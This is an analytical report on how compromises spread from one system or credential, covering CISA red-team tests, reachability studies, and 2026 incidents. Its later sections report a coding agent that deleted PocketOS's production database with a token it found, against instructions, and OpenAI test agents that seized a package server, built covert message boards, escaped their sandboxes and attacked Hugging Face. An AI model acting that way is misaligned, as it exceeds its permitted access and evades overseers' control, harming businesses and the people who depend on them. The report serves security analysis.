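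The outside participant's break-in showed that the flaw was easier to use than the leaders had assumed, and the leaders then supported a fix. CISA reports nothing that would have corrected their estimate of the impact before its own team spread through the network. CISA also reached its verdict after seeing how far the team got, which makes the misjudgement look more obvious than it may have been. But the leaders' own staff had told them about the risk, so they did not need hindsight to take it seriously. The security staff were also at fault, because they never checked whether the filter worked.

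### How much five tests can show

Five organisations are too few to estimate a rate, and four of them asked for the test. Organisations may volunteer because they take security seriously or because they suspect a problem, so it is hard to tell which way this biases the results. The federal agency, which did not volunteer, also did badly.

CISA also chooses which tests to write about, and it may prefer those with striking lessons. Starks notes that it has published few such accounts since 2023. Some evidence suggests that the published cases are not unusual. In *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, CISA says that its teams get access to the central Windows directory in most assessments, and that it rarely finds defenders who can secure and monitor that directory quickly and effectively. This covers unpublished tests as well, although CISA gives no numbers.

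The teams were skilled, had months to work and were trying to reach important systems. Like the red team recordings from Los Alamos and DARPA, their results cannot show how often an ordinary fault or an agent's mistake would spread that far.

The evidence is somewhat stronger because the teams did not choose their starting points based on what they were connected to. In both tests from the 2024 advisories, they chose people to email because they dealt with the public or outsiders, and servers because of known flaws. If only a few machines on these networks had led to important systems, the teams would have needed a good deal of luck to start on one so often. But they made several attempts at each organisation, and CISA does not report how many of the other machines would have led nowhere.

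## Network studies of how far one compromised machine can lead

CISA's teams tried only a few starting points on each network. Researchers who have an organisation's login records can try thousands, including machines that give access to no others, because they calculate the routes instead of breaking in. Their estimates of how far an attacker could get from one machine range from about three machines to more than half the network, and much of that variation comes from which links they count.

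### From login records to a graph

Hagberg, Lemons and colleagues explain the method in *Connected Components and Credential Hopping in Authentication Graphs* (2014), using nine months of records from Los Alamos National Laboratory. Each of the 708 million records contains a time, a user and a computer. The researchers draw a line between a user and a computer if the user logged in there at least once during the period studied. On one ten-hour working day, about 1.9 million logins produced 39,842 lines between 8,272 users and 9,857 computers.

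Suppose Ana uses computers 1 and 2, and Ben uses computers 2 and 3. Computers often keep a copy of a user's credential so the user doesn't have to retype a password. Someone who controls computer 1 might therefore be able to use Ana's credential to get into computer 2, and then Ben's to get into computer 3. Nobody uses both 1 and 3, so the owner of computer 1 may never have heard of computer 3.

Reachability is the number or share of machines someone could get to from a given starting point by following these lines. Hagberg and colleagues use a related measure, the size of the largest group of computers in which a chain of lines connects every pair. About 9,000 of the roughly 10,000 computers had only one user that day and would have looked isolated to anyone examining them one at a time. But the median user logged in to four computers, and a few computers had more than 1,000 users.

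The researchers then calculated what would happen if each computer could store only a few credentials and had to discard the oldest to make room. The largest group shrank gradually as they lowered the limit. To get it below a tenth of its original size, they needed a limit of two, which they thought impractical. The group shrank much more sharply when they also limited how many computers each user could be logged in to at once. It had 1,476 computers when both limits were five and 26 when both were three.

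A simplified model explains the jump. Each of *n* computers stores the credentials of *d* users, picked at random from *m*. An attacker who reaches a computer with one credential finds *d* − 1 others there, and each of those is stored on about *dn*/*m* computers. So each computer leads to about *d*(*d* − 1)*n*/*m* more. If that number is below 1, chains soon die out and every group stays small, but if it is above 1, chains keep growing and one group includes a large share of the network. The researchers used 1,000 computers and 10,000 users, which roughly matches the busier part of the laboratory's network. With those values, the number is 0.6 for a limit of three credentials per computer, 1.2 for four and 2 for five.

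Near that threshold, slightly loosening a login rule can greatly increase a machine's reach, even if nobody has changed the machine itself. Its owner would then have no reason to reconsider its rating.

The Los Alamos graph has two weaknesses as a measure of danger. It treats all logins alike, although an ordinary user often can't get at other people's credentials on a shared machine. The researchers also assumed that people would keep working the same way under the new limits, which they say is probably wrong.

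### Counting only administrator rights

In *Heat-ray*, Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) used a stricter kind of link, connecting each machine to the accounts that had logged in to it, and each account to the machines it could administer, directly or through a group. An administrator can change almost anything on a machine, so a chain of these links gives an attacker more control than a chain of ordinary logins. They called the resulting spread an "identity snowball", because each newly compromised machine may give the attacker more accounts to use on others.

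The data came from one unnamed organisation with 197,631 machines and covered eight and a half days in March 2007. The researchers picked 1,000 machines at random from those where somebody had logged in. An attacker starting from any one of 981 of these could reach more than 1,000 others. The researchers kept the exact numbers above 1,000 confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a typical machine led to 1% of the network or to nearly all of it.

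Dunagan and colleagues blame an accumulation of decisions that were each reasonable at the time. In one of their examples, a machine will be used to present new technology, but nobody has chosen the presenter yet, so an administrator gives rights on it to a large existing group and forgets to withdraw them afterwards. The administrator is thinking about one machine and one event, and has no tool that would show the effect on the rest of the network.

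The researchers built a tool called Heat-ray, which examines the whole graph and proposes links to remove. An administrator accepts or rejects each proposal. Nine of the changes accepted in the first round withdrew rights from large groups, and another 69 dealt with automated scripts that had been logging in to many machines with powerful accounts. On the revised graph, only 453 machines in a fresh sample of 1,000 could reach more than 1,000 others. After ten rounds, which took less than three hours in all, the figure was 41.

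They compared this with two rules of thumb: remove administrator rights from groups with many members and many machines, and restrict each of the most powerful accounts to one machine. Even with both rules applied, more than 240 of the 1,000 starting machines could still reach over 1,000 others. Because the rules are based on the size of each group or account, they miss modest permissions that join two large parts of the network.

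### One network, two very different answers

Powell models an intruder as an infection that spreads from machine to machine along administrator links until it can reach no more machines. On Powell's network, an average of just under three systems were reachable, based only on the administrator accounts kept permanently on each machine.

Powell then added the credentials that administrators leave on machines where they are, or recently were, logged in. A week of logs showed such credentials on 362 systems, about a tenth of the network. Adding them raised the number of links from 8,747 to 547,334.

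| Credentials counted | Systems in the graph | Average number of systems reachable |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent local accounts | 3,389 | 2.9 |
| The same, with remote use of local accounts disabled | 3,514 | 1.9 |
| Permanent accounts and logged-in administrators | 3,601 | 373 |
| The same, with Windows credential protection on every system | 3,578 | 270 |

The number of systems varies because Powell merged near-duplicates separately for each graph. The network did not change between the first row and the third. An assessor who checked only which accounts each machine held would have underestimated the average reach by a factor of more than 100.

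The average of 373 comes from a very uneven distribution. Nearly all the added links start from the 362 systems with an administrator's credentials on them, so a small minority of systems probably led to much of the network while most still led to very little. Only about 230 systems had a route to a machine where one of the network's most powerful administrators was logged in, so a developer who assumed that a randomly chosen system had no such route would have been right more than nine times in ten.

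The exceptions are much harder to identify. Using only the permanent accounts, Powell found 56 systems that were unusually good at spreading an infection, all of them workstations. Two of the most prominent each led to 80 other systems. The first had direct access to 73, which an ordinary review of permissions would probably reveal. The second had direct access to only 26 and reached the rest through chains of up to five steps, and Powell points out that no single account was the problem. Disabling remote use of local accounts in the model cut the second workstation's reach from 80 systems to three, but the first still reached 67.

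The 2007 network looks far more exposed than Powell's. This may be partly because Dunagan and colleagues assumed that anyone who had logged in to a machine would do so again, while Powell checked whether each type of login leaves a reusable credential behind. The 2007 organisation had also given administrator rights on some machines to groups of several thousand accounts. The two studies can't show how much each difference matters, and two networks are too few to show what is normal.

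### Real connections, random weaknesses

*Enterprise Cyber Resiliency Against Lateral Movement* (Chen, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) adds the applications through which machines communicate. Its graph of a large enterprise, built from real event logs and network traffic, has 5,863 users, 4,474 hosts and three applications. It also has 8,413 records of a user accessing a host and 6,230 records of one host communicating with another through an application.

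In each of ten trials, the researchers randomly chose five hosts to treat as already compromised. They gave every host a random level of protection between 0 and 1. For a random tenth of the application-host pairs, they also set a random probability that the application would let an intruder in. With no defences added, the intruder could reach more than half of the hosts. The study did not measure how well protected the real machines were, so that figure reflects this enterprise's connections combined with invented weaknesses.

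Starting from five hosts at once also raises the result. Suppose, for simplicity, that half of a network forms one connected group and every other machine is isolated. Five random starting hosts would include at least one in the group about 97% of the time, so they would reach about 48% of the network on average. A single random host would be in the group only half the time, for an average reach of about 25%. The "more than half" figure therefore doesn't measure how much of a network one compromised test server could affect.

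Chen and colleagues also tested a form of segmentation that divides accounts instead of the network. A person who uses one account for everything gets a second account for certain machines. They can still reach the same machines, but a stolen credential no longer works on all of those machines. When the researchers did this for 15% of the access records, starting with the hosts that the most users could access, reachability fell to nearly a third of its initial value. This was the most effective strategy they tried, but it needed the most extra accounts, and they acknowledge that people may not want to manage them.

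They also found that strengthening the least protected hosts first worked less well than choosing hosts by their position in the graph. This is further evidence against judging a machine by its own properties. However, the protection levels were random, and a real organisation's weakest machines might be in more important positions.

A second experiment in the same study uses what the researchers call actual lateral movement attacks. An appendix explains that automated scripts carried them out on a testbed of nearly 2,000 virtual machines. Almost every host was reachable at the start, but protecting fewer than 1.5% of the links between applications and hosts cut the reachable share to about 10%. The experiment is useful for comparing defences, but it cannot show how often a real compromise spreads, because the scripts were written to spread.

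### Why reachability is not a probability

Reachability is the number of machines an intruder could reach if every step worked. Dunagan and colleagues mention that segmentation or a firewall will sometimes block a step, and that their database may contain routes an intruder would never discover. Steps can also fail because credentials expire. At Los Alamos, one common type of credential lasted ten hours by default, although another could remain on a machine until someone restarted it.

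The more moves an intruder makes, the more likely it is to be detected. In one variation, Powell assumes a 10% chance of detection at each move, so the intruder would complete three moves unnoticed about 73% of the time and five moves about 59% of the time. Powell chose the 10% to illustrate the method and did not measure it. Converting a particular network's reachability into a probability would require a detection rate measured for that network.

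Intruders also don't take over every machine they can. Dunagan and colleagues calculated that an intruder could take over more than 700 other machines within a day from a typical starting machine, even if every credential vanished immediately after its owner logged in. The intruders at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had about ten months on a network of more than 26,000 systems. The audit reports that they compromised four, and they may not have wanted more.

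For these reasons, reachability is an upper bound on spread, but only through the links the researchers counted. None of these graphs would contain the file of old passwords that CISA's team found in a federal agency's shared folder, or the permissions of Microsoft's forgotten test application. They also leave out an organisation's dependence on another system's data. A machine with a reachability of zero can therefore still have a large blast radius.

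Unlike an intruder, an agent that makes a mistake usually has no reason to follow a long chain, though it might if it were confused. It would have to pick up and use a new credential at each step. The direct links matter more, because the agent can use them with the access it already has. In Powell's network, the systems with logged-in administrators gained an average of roughly 1,500 direct links each. An agent running under one of those logins could affect a large part of the network in one step, even if the machine it ran on was unimportant.

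### What incident reports can add

Estimating how often compromises spread requires the number of intrusions in some period and the number that went beyond the first machine. Companies that investigate breaches are the obvious source, since they see many cases and write annual reports.

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. Mandiant, a security business owned by Google, found that the median dwell time, or how long an intruder is inside before anyone notices, rose from 11 days to 14. Half of the intrusions therefore went unnoticed for two weeks or more, which leaves plenty of time to spread. The 2017 study that Powell cites reported a much higher average of 191 days, but a few very long intrusions can raise an average, and the two studies cover different incidents.

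Tomlinson and Valerio (2026), writing for Google Cloud, highlight a median "hand-off" of 22 seconds, the time one criminal group takes to pass its access to another. This is the shortest time in the Mandiant data, but it does not measure how quickly an intruder moves from the first machine to the second. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* also reports that software flaws accounted for 32% of the investigations where Mandiant could identify the way in, and voice phishing for 11%. These percentages describe how intrusions began, not how far they spread.

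Powell cites a 2018 report by CrowdStrike, another security company, which put the average time between entry and the first move to another machine at two hours. Staff at the water utility in CISA's test isolated three workstations within 20 minutes, well under that average. But the average can only include intrusions in which the intruder moved, so it doesn't measure what share of intrusions spread.

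None of these figures gives the share of intrusions that stayed on one machine, and investigators' caseloads would be a poor basis for calculating it. Mandiant (2026) bases its metrics on its own consultants' investigations of targeted attacks. The data omit break-ins that nobody detected, break-ins that an organisation's own staff cleaned up, and accidents, including an agent's mistakes. Organisations are more likely to hire outside investigators when harm has spread, so a rate of spread calculated from these cases would probably be too high for compromises in general.

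### Public data on spread

The public recordings of entire networks that Larroche examined in July 2026 avoid the investigators' selection problem, but they contain only four intrusions, all by red teams. In the Los Alamos data released in 2015, all the labelled attack events belong to one simulated intrusion, and nearly all of them come from one host. The other three intrusions are attack scenarios in the DARPA data.

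Researchers' counts of the attack events in the DARPA data differ widely. Some researchers labelled all traffic from a compromised machine as malicious, which gives about 25,000 events but includes much legitimate activity. Others traced the programs the red team was known to have run and found 563 events, of which only 15 were lateral movement. Larroche added a manual search and found 1,359, including 249 lateral movement events.

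Larroche then retested three well-known programs for detecting lateral movement with more realistic data and labels, and all three did worse than their developers had reported. One of them, Argus, still did very well on the Los Alamos data by one common measure. Given a malicious event and a harmless one, it would rank the malicious one as more suspicious about 98% of the time. But only 702 of the roughly 370 million events in the test data were malicious, so even with a tiny false-alarm rate, false alarms would far outnumber real ones. Argus's average precision, which is the share of its alarms that are genuine, averaged over different levels of sensitivity, was 0.09%, compared with the 32% its developers had reported.

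Detection this poor also weakens the evidence that a compromise stayed on one machine. An organisation relying on such a tool would have to find the real alarm among roughly 1,000 false ones. If it missed that alarm, it might record the compromise as contained.

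## Credentials thought to be minor: PocketOS and Vercel in April 2026

Two incidents made public within a week of each other in April 2026 depended on permissions that login records would not show. In one, an AI agent deleted PocketOS's production database using a token the company had created to manage web addresses. In the other, an intruder read settings that Vercel customers had left under the less protected of two labels.

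### The deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS, a small maker of car-rental software, kept its data with the cloud hosting company Railway and was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Crane, gives the fullest account of the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it encountered a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, Railway's unit of storage. It searched for a token that would allow this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the production database along with its backups.

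The PocketOS deletion happened on Friday 24 April, though accounts disagree about the date. Crane's own post places it on a Friday afternoon, the day after a Railway announcement of 23 April, and the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS Production Database Was Reportedly Deleted by Cursor AI Agent* (2026) also gives 24 April. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists the incident under 27 April. Leib's ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026), implies Saturday 25 April by calling Sunday 26 April the day after the deletion.

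### Four judgements that failed

PocketOS treated staging as separate from production. Railway offers separate environments, and Abdelwahab writes in the company's statement on the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that an action in one does not affect another. But the token covered the whole account, so it worked on both.

It is unclear whether staging and production shared the deleted volume or the agent mistook a production volume for a staging one. Abdelwahab calls it a production volume, while the agent wrote in its explanation that it had not checked whether the volume was shared. If it was shared, the two environments were already connected before the agent started work.

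The second mistake concerned the token, which PocketOS had created to add and remove custom web domains. Crane says that Railway gave no warning that the token could do anything else, and that PocketOS would never have stored it had they known. Crane wrote this after the damage was done and PocketOS had contacted lawyers, so it is not a neutral record of what anyone believed beforehand. But Railway largely confirms the account. Abdelwahab acknowledges that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required.

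Crane also claims that every Railway token has unlimited authority. Abdelwahab contradicts this, saying that customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment. But those limits only control where a token works, and he mentions no ordinary token restricted to a single kind of task. If the domains belonged to production, a token limited to production might still have been able to delete the database there. Railway did offer finer permissions, but for outside applications acting on a user's behalf.

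PocketOS also believed that its backups would survive the loss of the database. But Railway kept a volume's backups in the same volume, creating the single unit of failure that Jarmak warns about. Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deleted its backups, though Crane says this warning was buried. Anyone who knew Railway mainly through its dashboard could also misjudge the risk, because a volume deleted there could be restored for 48 hours, while the older route that the agent used deleted it immediately.

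The agent made the last mistake. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would be "scoped to staging only" and had not checked. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a model generates such an explanation after the event, and it can sound convincing even if it is wrong. The action itself is better evidence, because the agent ran a destructive command that the user had not requested, which the project's instructions prohibited. Even if the guess had been correct, the agent would have destroyed a staging volume that nobody had asked it to touch.

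At PocketOS, three apparent layers of protection (separate environments, a limited token and backups) all depended on what one token could do. If each layer failed independently in one of every 100 incidents, all three would fail together once in a million. If a single over-powerful token defeats all three, they fail together about as often as somebody leaves such a token within reach, which could be nearer once in 100.

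### The outage and the recovery

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that no longer had any record of them. Crane spent the day helping these businesses reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system continued to bill some newer customers who had no account in the restored database.

The harm had spread from staging to a more important system, the third of four outcomes in this report's classification of incidents. The rental companies suffered because they depended on PocketOS's data, not because the agent entered their own systems. The Johnson Space Center similarly depended on data from the Deep Space Network.

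The OECD entry lists a 30-hour outage, but that figure probably comes from Crane's post, which appeared a little over 30 hours after the deletion. By then PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup and its customers were working again, with large gaps in their records. Railway restored the missing data on Sunday, about two days after the agent deleted it. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Leib that his team restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. Most of the delay therefore came before that conversation. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

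Railway could recover the data because it keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site in case of hardware failure or a natural disaster. Abdelwahab says the deletion had made PocketOS's ordinary backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Crane reported on Saturday that Railway still could not say whether recovery was possible. PocketOS had underestimated the token's blast radius before the deletion, but for a day or so afterwards it had good reason to expect a larger permanent loss than it suffered.

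Other customers can't count on the same kind of recovery. In a thread on Railway's support forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another business asked for it after deleting data inside a database whose volume still existed. The reply was that the two situations were very different, because Railway keeps safeguards for the deletion of a whole volume. Those safeguards did not cover the data this business had deleted.

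*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report from July, describes a similar mistake made a few months later by an agent running Claude Opus 5. The agent confused a live database with a test one, and the outcome was worse because backups saved only part of the data.

### Who was at fault

Crane blames Cursor for not enforcing the safeguards it advertised, and Railway for the way it designed tokens, deletions and backups. In a statement to Leib, Cooper blames a "rogue customer AI" that the customer had given a token with full permissions, which suggests that PocketOS handed the agent the token. But Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, agrees with Crane that the agent found it on the user's machine.

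TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* puts more responsibility on PocketOS, for using the agent on live infrastructure rather than strictly in a test environment. Crane describes a staging task, which is compatible with TechSpot's account because the machine held a token that worked on production.

Railway's users were divided too. In sungkhum's forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one person wrote that anyone who did not leave a production key in a random file should be fine, while others wanted Railway to limit what its keys could do. When Tom's Hardware reported the recovery, it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident.

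PocketOS left a powerful token where an agent could read it, and could have found the warning about backups. But Railway was better placed to prevent the deletion, since it knew what its tokens could do and already delayed the same action in its dashboard. It has now applied the 48-hour delay to the route the agent used. The delay protects even a customer who has misjudged the token, the environment and the volume. It also doesn't depend on a security team reacting within nine seconds, which none could do. It would not stop an agent with a similar token from exposing or changing production data.

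### From one employee's AI tool to Vercel's customers

Vercel hosts websites and applications for other companies. Its breach began at Context.ai, a small company whose AI Office Suite offered agents that could write documents and act in a user's other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), Vercel was not a customer, but at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted the tool "Allow All" permissions. Vercel's Google account settings appear to have allowed this.

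In March 2026, Context.ai stopped an intrusion into its cloud systems. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to investigate, informed one customer it had identified as affected, and closed the product. In April, partly through information from Vercel, it learned that the intruder had probably also stolen tokens from the product's users, which let one application act in another on a person's behalf. Context.ai therefore did not know for about a month after the investigation that the breach had put Vercel at risk.

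The intruder used a stolen token to take over the employee's Google account, and through it the employee's Vercel account. Vercel (2026) reports that the intruder then got into its internal systems and decrypted some of its customers' environment variables. These are settings an application uses when it is built or run, such as the address of a website or the password to a database.

Vercel announced the breach on 19 April and contacted what it called a limited subset of customers. It later found a few more compromised accounts and closed the incident on 16 October. The breach had spread first to Vercel and then to its customers.

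Trend Micro initially made the opposite mistake to Context.ai's and overstated the blast radius. *The Vercel Breach* (2026) at first described a platform-wide exposure and a 22-month intrusion. Two days after Vercel's announcement, Trend Micro corrected the duration to about two months, limited the exposure to the teams whose access the intruder had compromised, and apologised for the overstatement.

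### How the optional label worked

Vercel's customers could mark an environment variable as "sensitive". According to Vercel's *Sensitive environment variables are now available*, the company encrypted every variable but could decrypt a sensitive one only during builds. Team members with permission could look up the value of an unmarked variable later, but nobody could read a sensitive value once it was saved.

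Trend Micro says that Vercel stored unmarked variables without encryption. This conflicts with Vercel's own description and with chief executive Guillermo Rauch's statement, quoted by The Stack, that customer data was "fully encrypted at rest". The difference hardly mattered to the affected customers, because the intruder had enough access to get the decrypted values.

Customers had to choose the label separately for each variable, and Trend Micro notes that it was off by default. According to Vercel's October 2025 guide, *Sensitive environment variables*, adding the label later meant removing the variable and entering it again. The label was also unavailable for the development environment, where programmers do their daily work.

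Trend Micro estimates that a project commonly has 10 to 30 variables, so a company with 50 projects would have 500 to 1,500. It counts all of these as credentials, which overstates the number because some are harmless settings. But somebody would still have had to check each variable to decide whether it needed the label.

### What an unmarked setting says about its owner

Rauch said that customers could designate variables as "non-sensitive". This makes the lower protection sound like a choice, although customers who did nothing also got it. SiliconANGLE's *Developer tooling provider Vercel discloses breach that exposed some users' data* (2026) said that the missing label might suggest the data was not very important, or that some users might have forgotten to add it.

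Vercel's advice suggests that many unmarked variables were important. The company told customers to treat any API keys (which let one program use another's services), tokens, database credentials and signing keys in those variables as potentially exposed, and to replace them as a priority. Deleting the project or the whole Vercel account would not be enough, because a stolen credential could still work on the customer's production systems elsewhere.

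Vercel confirmed that the breach had not affected Cloudsmith, a software company, but Cloudsmith still replaced the credentials it had kept in variables not marked as sensitive. One case does not show how common this practice was, but it shows that an organisation with its own security team could keep real credentials in such variables.

An unmarked variable is therefore poor evidence that its owner thought the contents were minor. The owner may have misjudged them or never considered the question. When a customer marked a variable as sensitive, they made that judgement before the breach, and published incidents rarely include evidence of this kind.

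Those judgements seem to have helped. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Vercel had no evidence that the intruder had accessed values marked sensitive. In the final version of its bulletin, six months later, Vercel still describes only unmarked variables as compromised. The intruder was decrypting whatever the systems would release, so the label probably protected the marked values.

This evidence is limited because it comes from Vercel, which has not said how many of the affected customers had marked anything as sensitive. It is still stronger evidence for a protection tier than CISA's test of the federal agency whose high-value servers had no noticeable extra protection, because at Vercel adding the label automatically changed who could read the value.

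Labeling a value sensitive did not protect it everywhere. Vercel began hiding sensitive values in its build logs only in July 2026, and the change applies to values of at least 32 characters (Healey, 2026, *Build logs now redact Sensitive Environment Variable values*). The application also has to use its database password, so an agent that controls the application could damage the database without seeing the password.

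### Changing the default

Within days of the breach, Vercel changed its command-line tool to mark new variables as sensitive unless the user opted out. The change covered variables for production and for the preview copies where teams check changes. On 21 April, Trend Micro wrote that Vercel had made the label easier to find in the dashboard, but that developers still had to switch it on there.

By late August, Vercel had replaced the switch with a choice between two types, as its *Environment variables now use Config and Secret types* explains. Members with access can read "Config" values but not "Secret" values, and Vercel tells customers to use Secret for passwords, API keys and tokens. Somebody following this rule only has to recognise what kind of value they have, without estimating how much harm it could do. Under this rule, PocketOS would have classified its domain token correctly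 even while believing that the token could only manage domains.

At the same time, Vercel retired an optional policy that let a team require every new production and preview variable to be marked sensitive, including harmless settings. Its replacement, also optional, requires a production secret to have a different value from the same secret in other environments, so a password stolen from a test copy should not also open production. The sensitive label doesn't provide this protection because it only limits who can read the value.

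Some variables are still awkward to protect. Connecting an outside service to Vercel may create variables automatically, and Vercel's *Config and Secret environment variables* says that customers can't change these to Secret from the ordinary list. They have to disconnect the service, replace its secrets, reconnect it with the right option and redeploy their projects, which a busy team might well put off.

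### An accident and an intrusion

Railway had another serious incident that October, six months after learning that a customer's token could do far more than its purpose required. This time, one of Railway's own credentials had the same problem. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes how an intruder obtained a credential that Railway had intended only for completing customers' builds, but that another internal system also accepted. The intruder eventually decrypted some of the variables belonging to at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000.

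| Credential | Intended use | What it also made possible |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS's Railway token | Managing web domains | Deleting the production database and its backups |
| Vercel employee's grant to Context.ai | Letting an AI tool work in other applications | Taking over the employee's accounts and entering Vercel's systems |
| Credentials in unmarked Vercel variables | Running customers' applications | Using whatever services accepted them |
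| Railway's build credential | Completing builds | Reading records of other customers' builds |

In each case, somebody intended the credential for a limited purpose, but the system that received it checked only whether it was valid for the request. Abdelwahab says Railway treated the agent's request as it would have treated one from an ordinary script. The agent was trying to finish a task and the intruders were trying to steal secrets, but their intent did not affect what the credentials allowed.

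Owners cannot always limit a credential to its purpose. Datta (2026) explains in *Railway's security incident* that anyone with a connection string for the database service Prisma Postgres can read and change the entire database. The customer cannot make the string read-only or restrict it to certain tables. A developer who needs it for one small report has to store a credential that gives full access to the database, and should protect it accordingly.

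The accident was much easier to notice than the intrusion. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion. The earliest public sign of the Vercel intrusion came from a customer who said that OpenAI had warned them on 10 April about a leaked key kept only at Vercel. That was nine days before Vercel told its customers to replace anything, though Trend Micro points out that this is a single report and does not prove that Vercel knew then.

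The repairs were different too. Railway could restore PocketOS's database from a copy, but Vercel's customers could not undo the exposure of their credentials. They had to replace each one and check whether anyone had already used it. The 48-hour delay that Railway added for deletions would not have helped them.

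## OpenAI's package server and the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

People can underrate a server, just as they underrate a credential, because they judge it by the job they gave it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks reached the internet through an internal server that was meant for installing software. From there they got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI knew the test was risky and had isolated the agents, but it underrated the server that supported the test.

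The fullest account is a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. It gives dates for what staff noticed and how they responded, so readers can compare each decision with what the agents had already done by then.

### Why the package server seemed safe

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find flaws in software and exploit them. OpenAI normally uses filters to stop its models from doing this, but it switched them off for the test because they would have hidden what the models could do. It relied instead on sandboxes, isolated environments with no direct internet access.

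The agents still needed to install software packages, ready-made pieces of code that computers usually download from public websites. OpenAI did not want the sandboxes to contact those sites directly, so it gave them access to a package server, its own copy of JFrog's Artifactory, which downloaded packages from the internet and passed them on. OpenAI says that it wanted to reduce direct outside access and make installation more reliable, and that its controls balanced security against usefulness, based on how it understood the threat at the time.

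OpenAI has not published an importance rating for the server. A rating based on its contents would probably have been low, since it presumably held mostly software that anyone could download. But the server could communicate with both the sandboxes and the internet, so its reach was much greater than its contents suggested. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described a "highly isolated environment" in which the agents could use the network only to install packages. That was the intended restriction, but it made the agents' isolation depend on the package server.

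Many separate training and testing jobs used the same credential for the server. The credential let agents save files there as well as download packages, so agents that were supposed to work alone could leave notes for one another. They began doing so in May and built a kind of message board. Like PocketOS's domain token, the credential allowed more than its purpose required, so the agents did not need to exploit a flaw.

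A shared service like this can undermine the isolation of every sandbox that uses it. Suppose 1,000 agents work in separate sandboxes, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out. There is about a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. If the agents cannot communicate, one gets out on average. If they can all read one another's notes, all 1,000 can use a single discovery, and the average rises to about 630 even though the individual sandboxes are no weaker.

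Those figures are invented, but the notes did spread widely. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, counted 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages on the message board. About 700 of those agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

### What staff noticed and what they decided

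OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before anyone outside the company noticed them.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Nothing that it has reported |
| 27 June | An alert about network scanning, which they traced to agents using the package server to exchange messages and as a stepping stone into the network | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
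| 5 July | The server had failed, and agents had administrator-level control of it | Rebuilt the server and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's announcement, the day before, that it had suffered a breach | Asked Hugging Face whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity by accounts associated with the server | Began stopping the tests, and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

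Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's report contains essentially no reasoning from its employees. METR and Redwood Research concentrated on 7 to 13 July, after the decisions of 27 June and 5 July. Readers therefore have to infer the assumptions behind those decisions from what staff knew and did.

The advice on 27 June was most likely based on the assumption that the activity would stay inside the research environment and do little harm there. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe and attack, so an alert about scanning may have looked like normal test activity. But the staff had already found that agents were using the server to reach other parts of the network, which was the main fact they needed to reconsider how important the server was.

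Agents had obtained administrator access to the server on the evening of 26 June, but OpenAI's report mentions evidence of this only in its account of the July investigation. When staff weighed the server's risk on 27 June, they probably knew that agents were misusing it but not that the agents already controlled it.

Time pressure is another possible explanation. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not monitoring tests of its newest models properly. According to the Times, the executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. Someone under that instruction might let a test continue without believing it was harmless. However, the warnings were about monitoring and do not show that anyone had identified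 the package server as a danger.

OpenAI responded much more strongly on 5 July. It took the server offline that day and cancelled the agents' credentials. It then removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the functions that contained the known flaw and reported the flaw to JFrog. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the company believed it had fixed the problem.

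The decision to resume on 7 July rested on the assumption that the problem was limited to one flaw and one credential, so a repaired server could safely go back to its old job. But the new server still connected the sandboxes to the internet. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. This showed only that those three requests did not work, though anyone who saw them fail might have been reassured. Within about a day of the restart, agents had reached the internet again through a flaw that OpenAI did not know about.

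In restarting the server, OpenAI also assumed that the fault lay there. During the weeks when agents had the message board and unauthorised internet access, OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the activity. Rebuilding the server deleted the old messages but could not change habits the model had picked up in training. By 8 July, agents had built a new message board another way. OpenAI now says that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels, and that this probably made the package server a more obvious choice.

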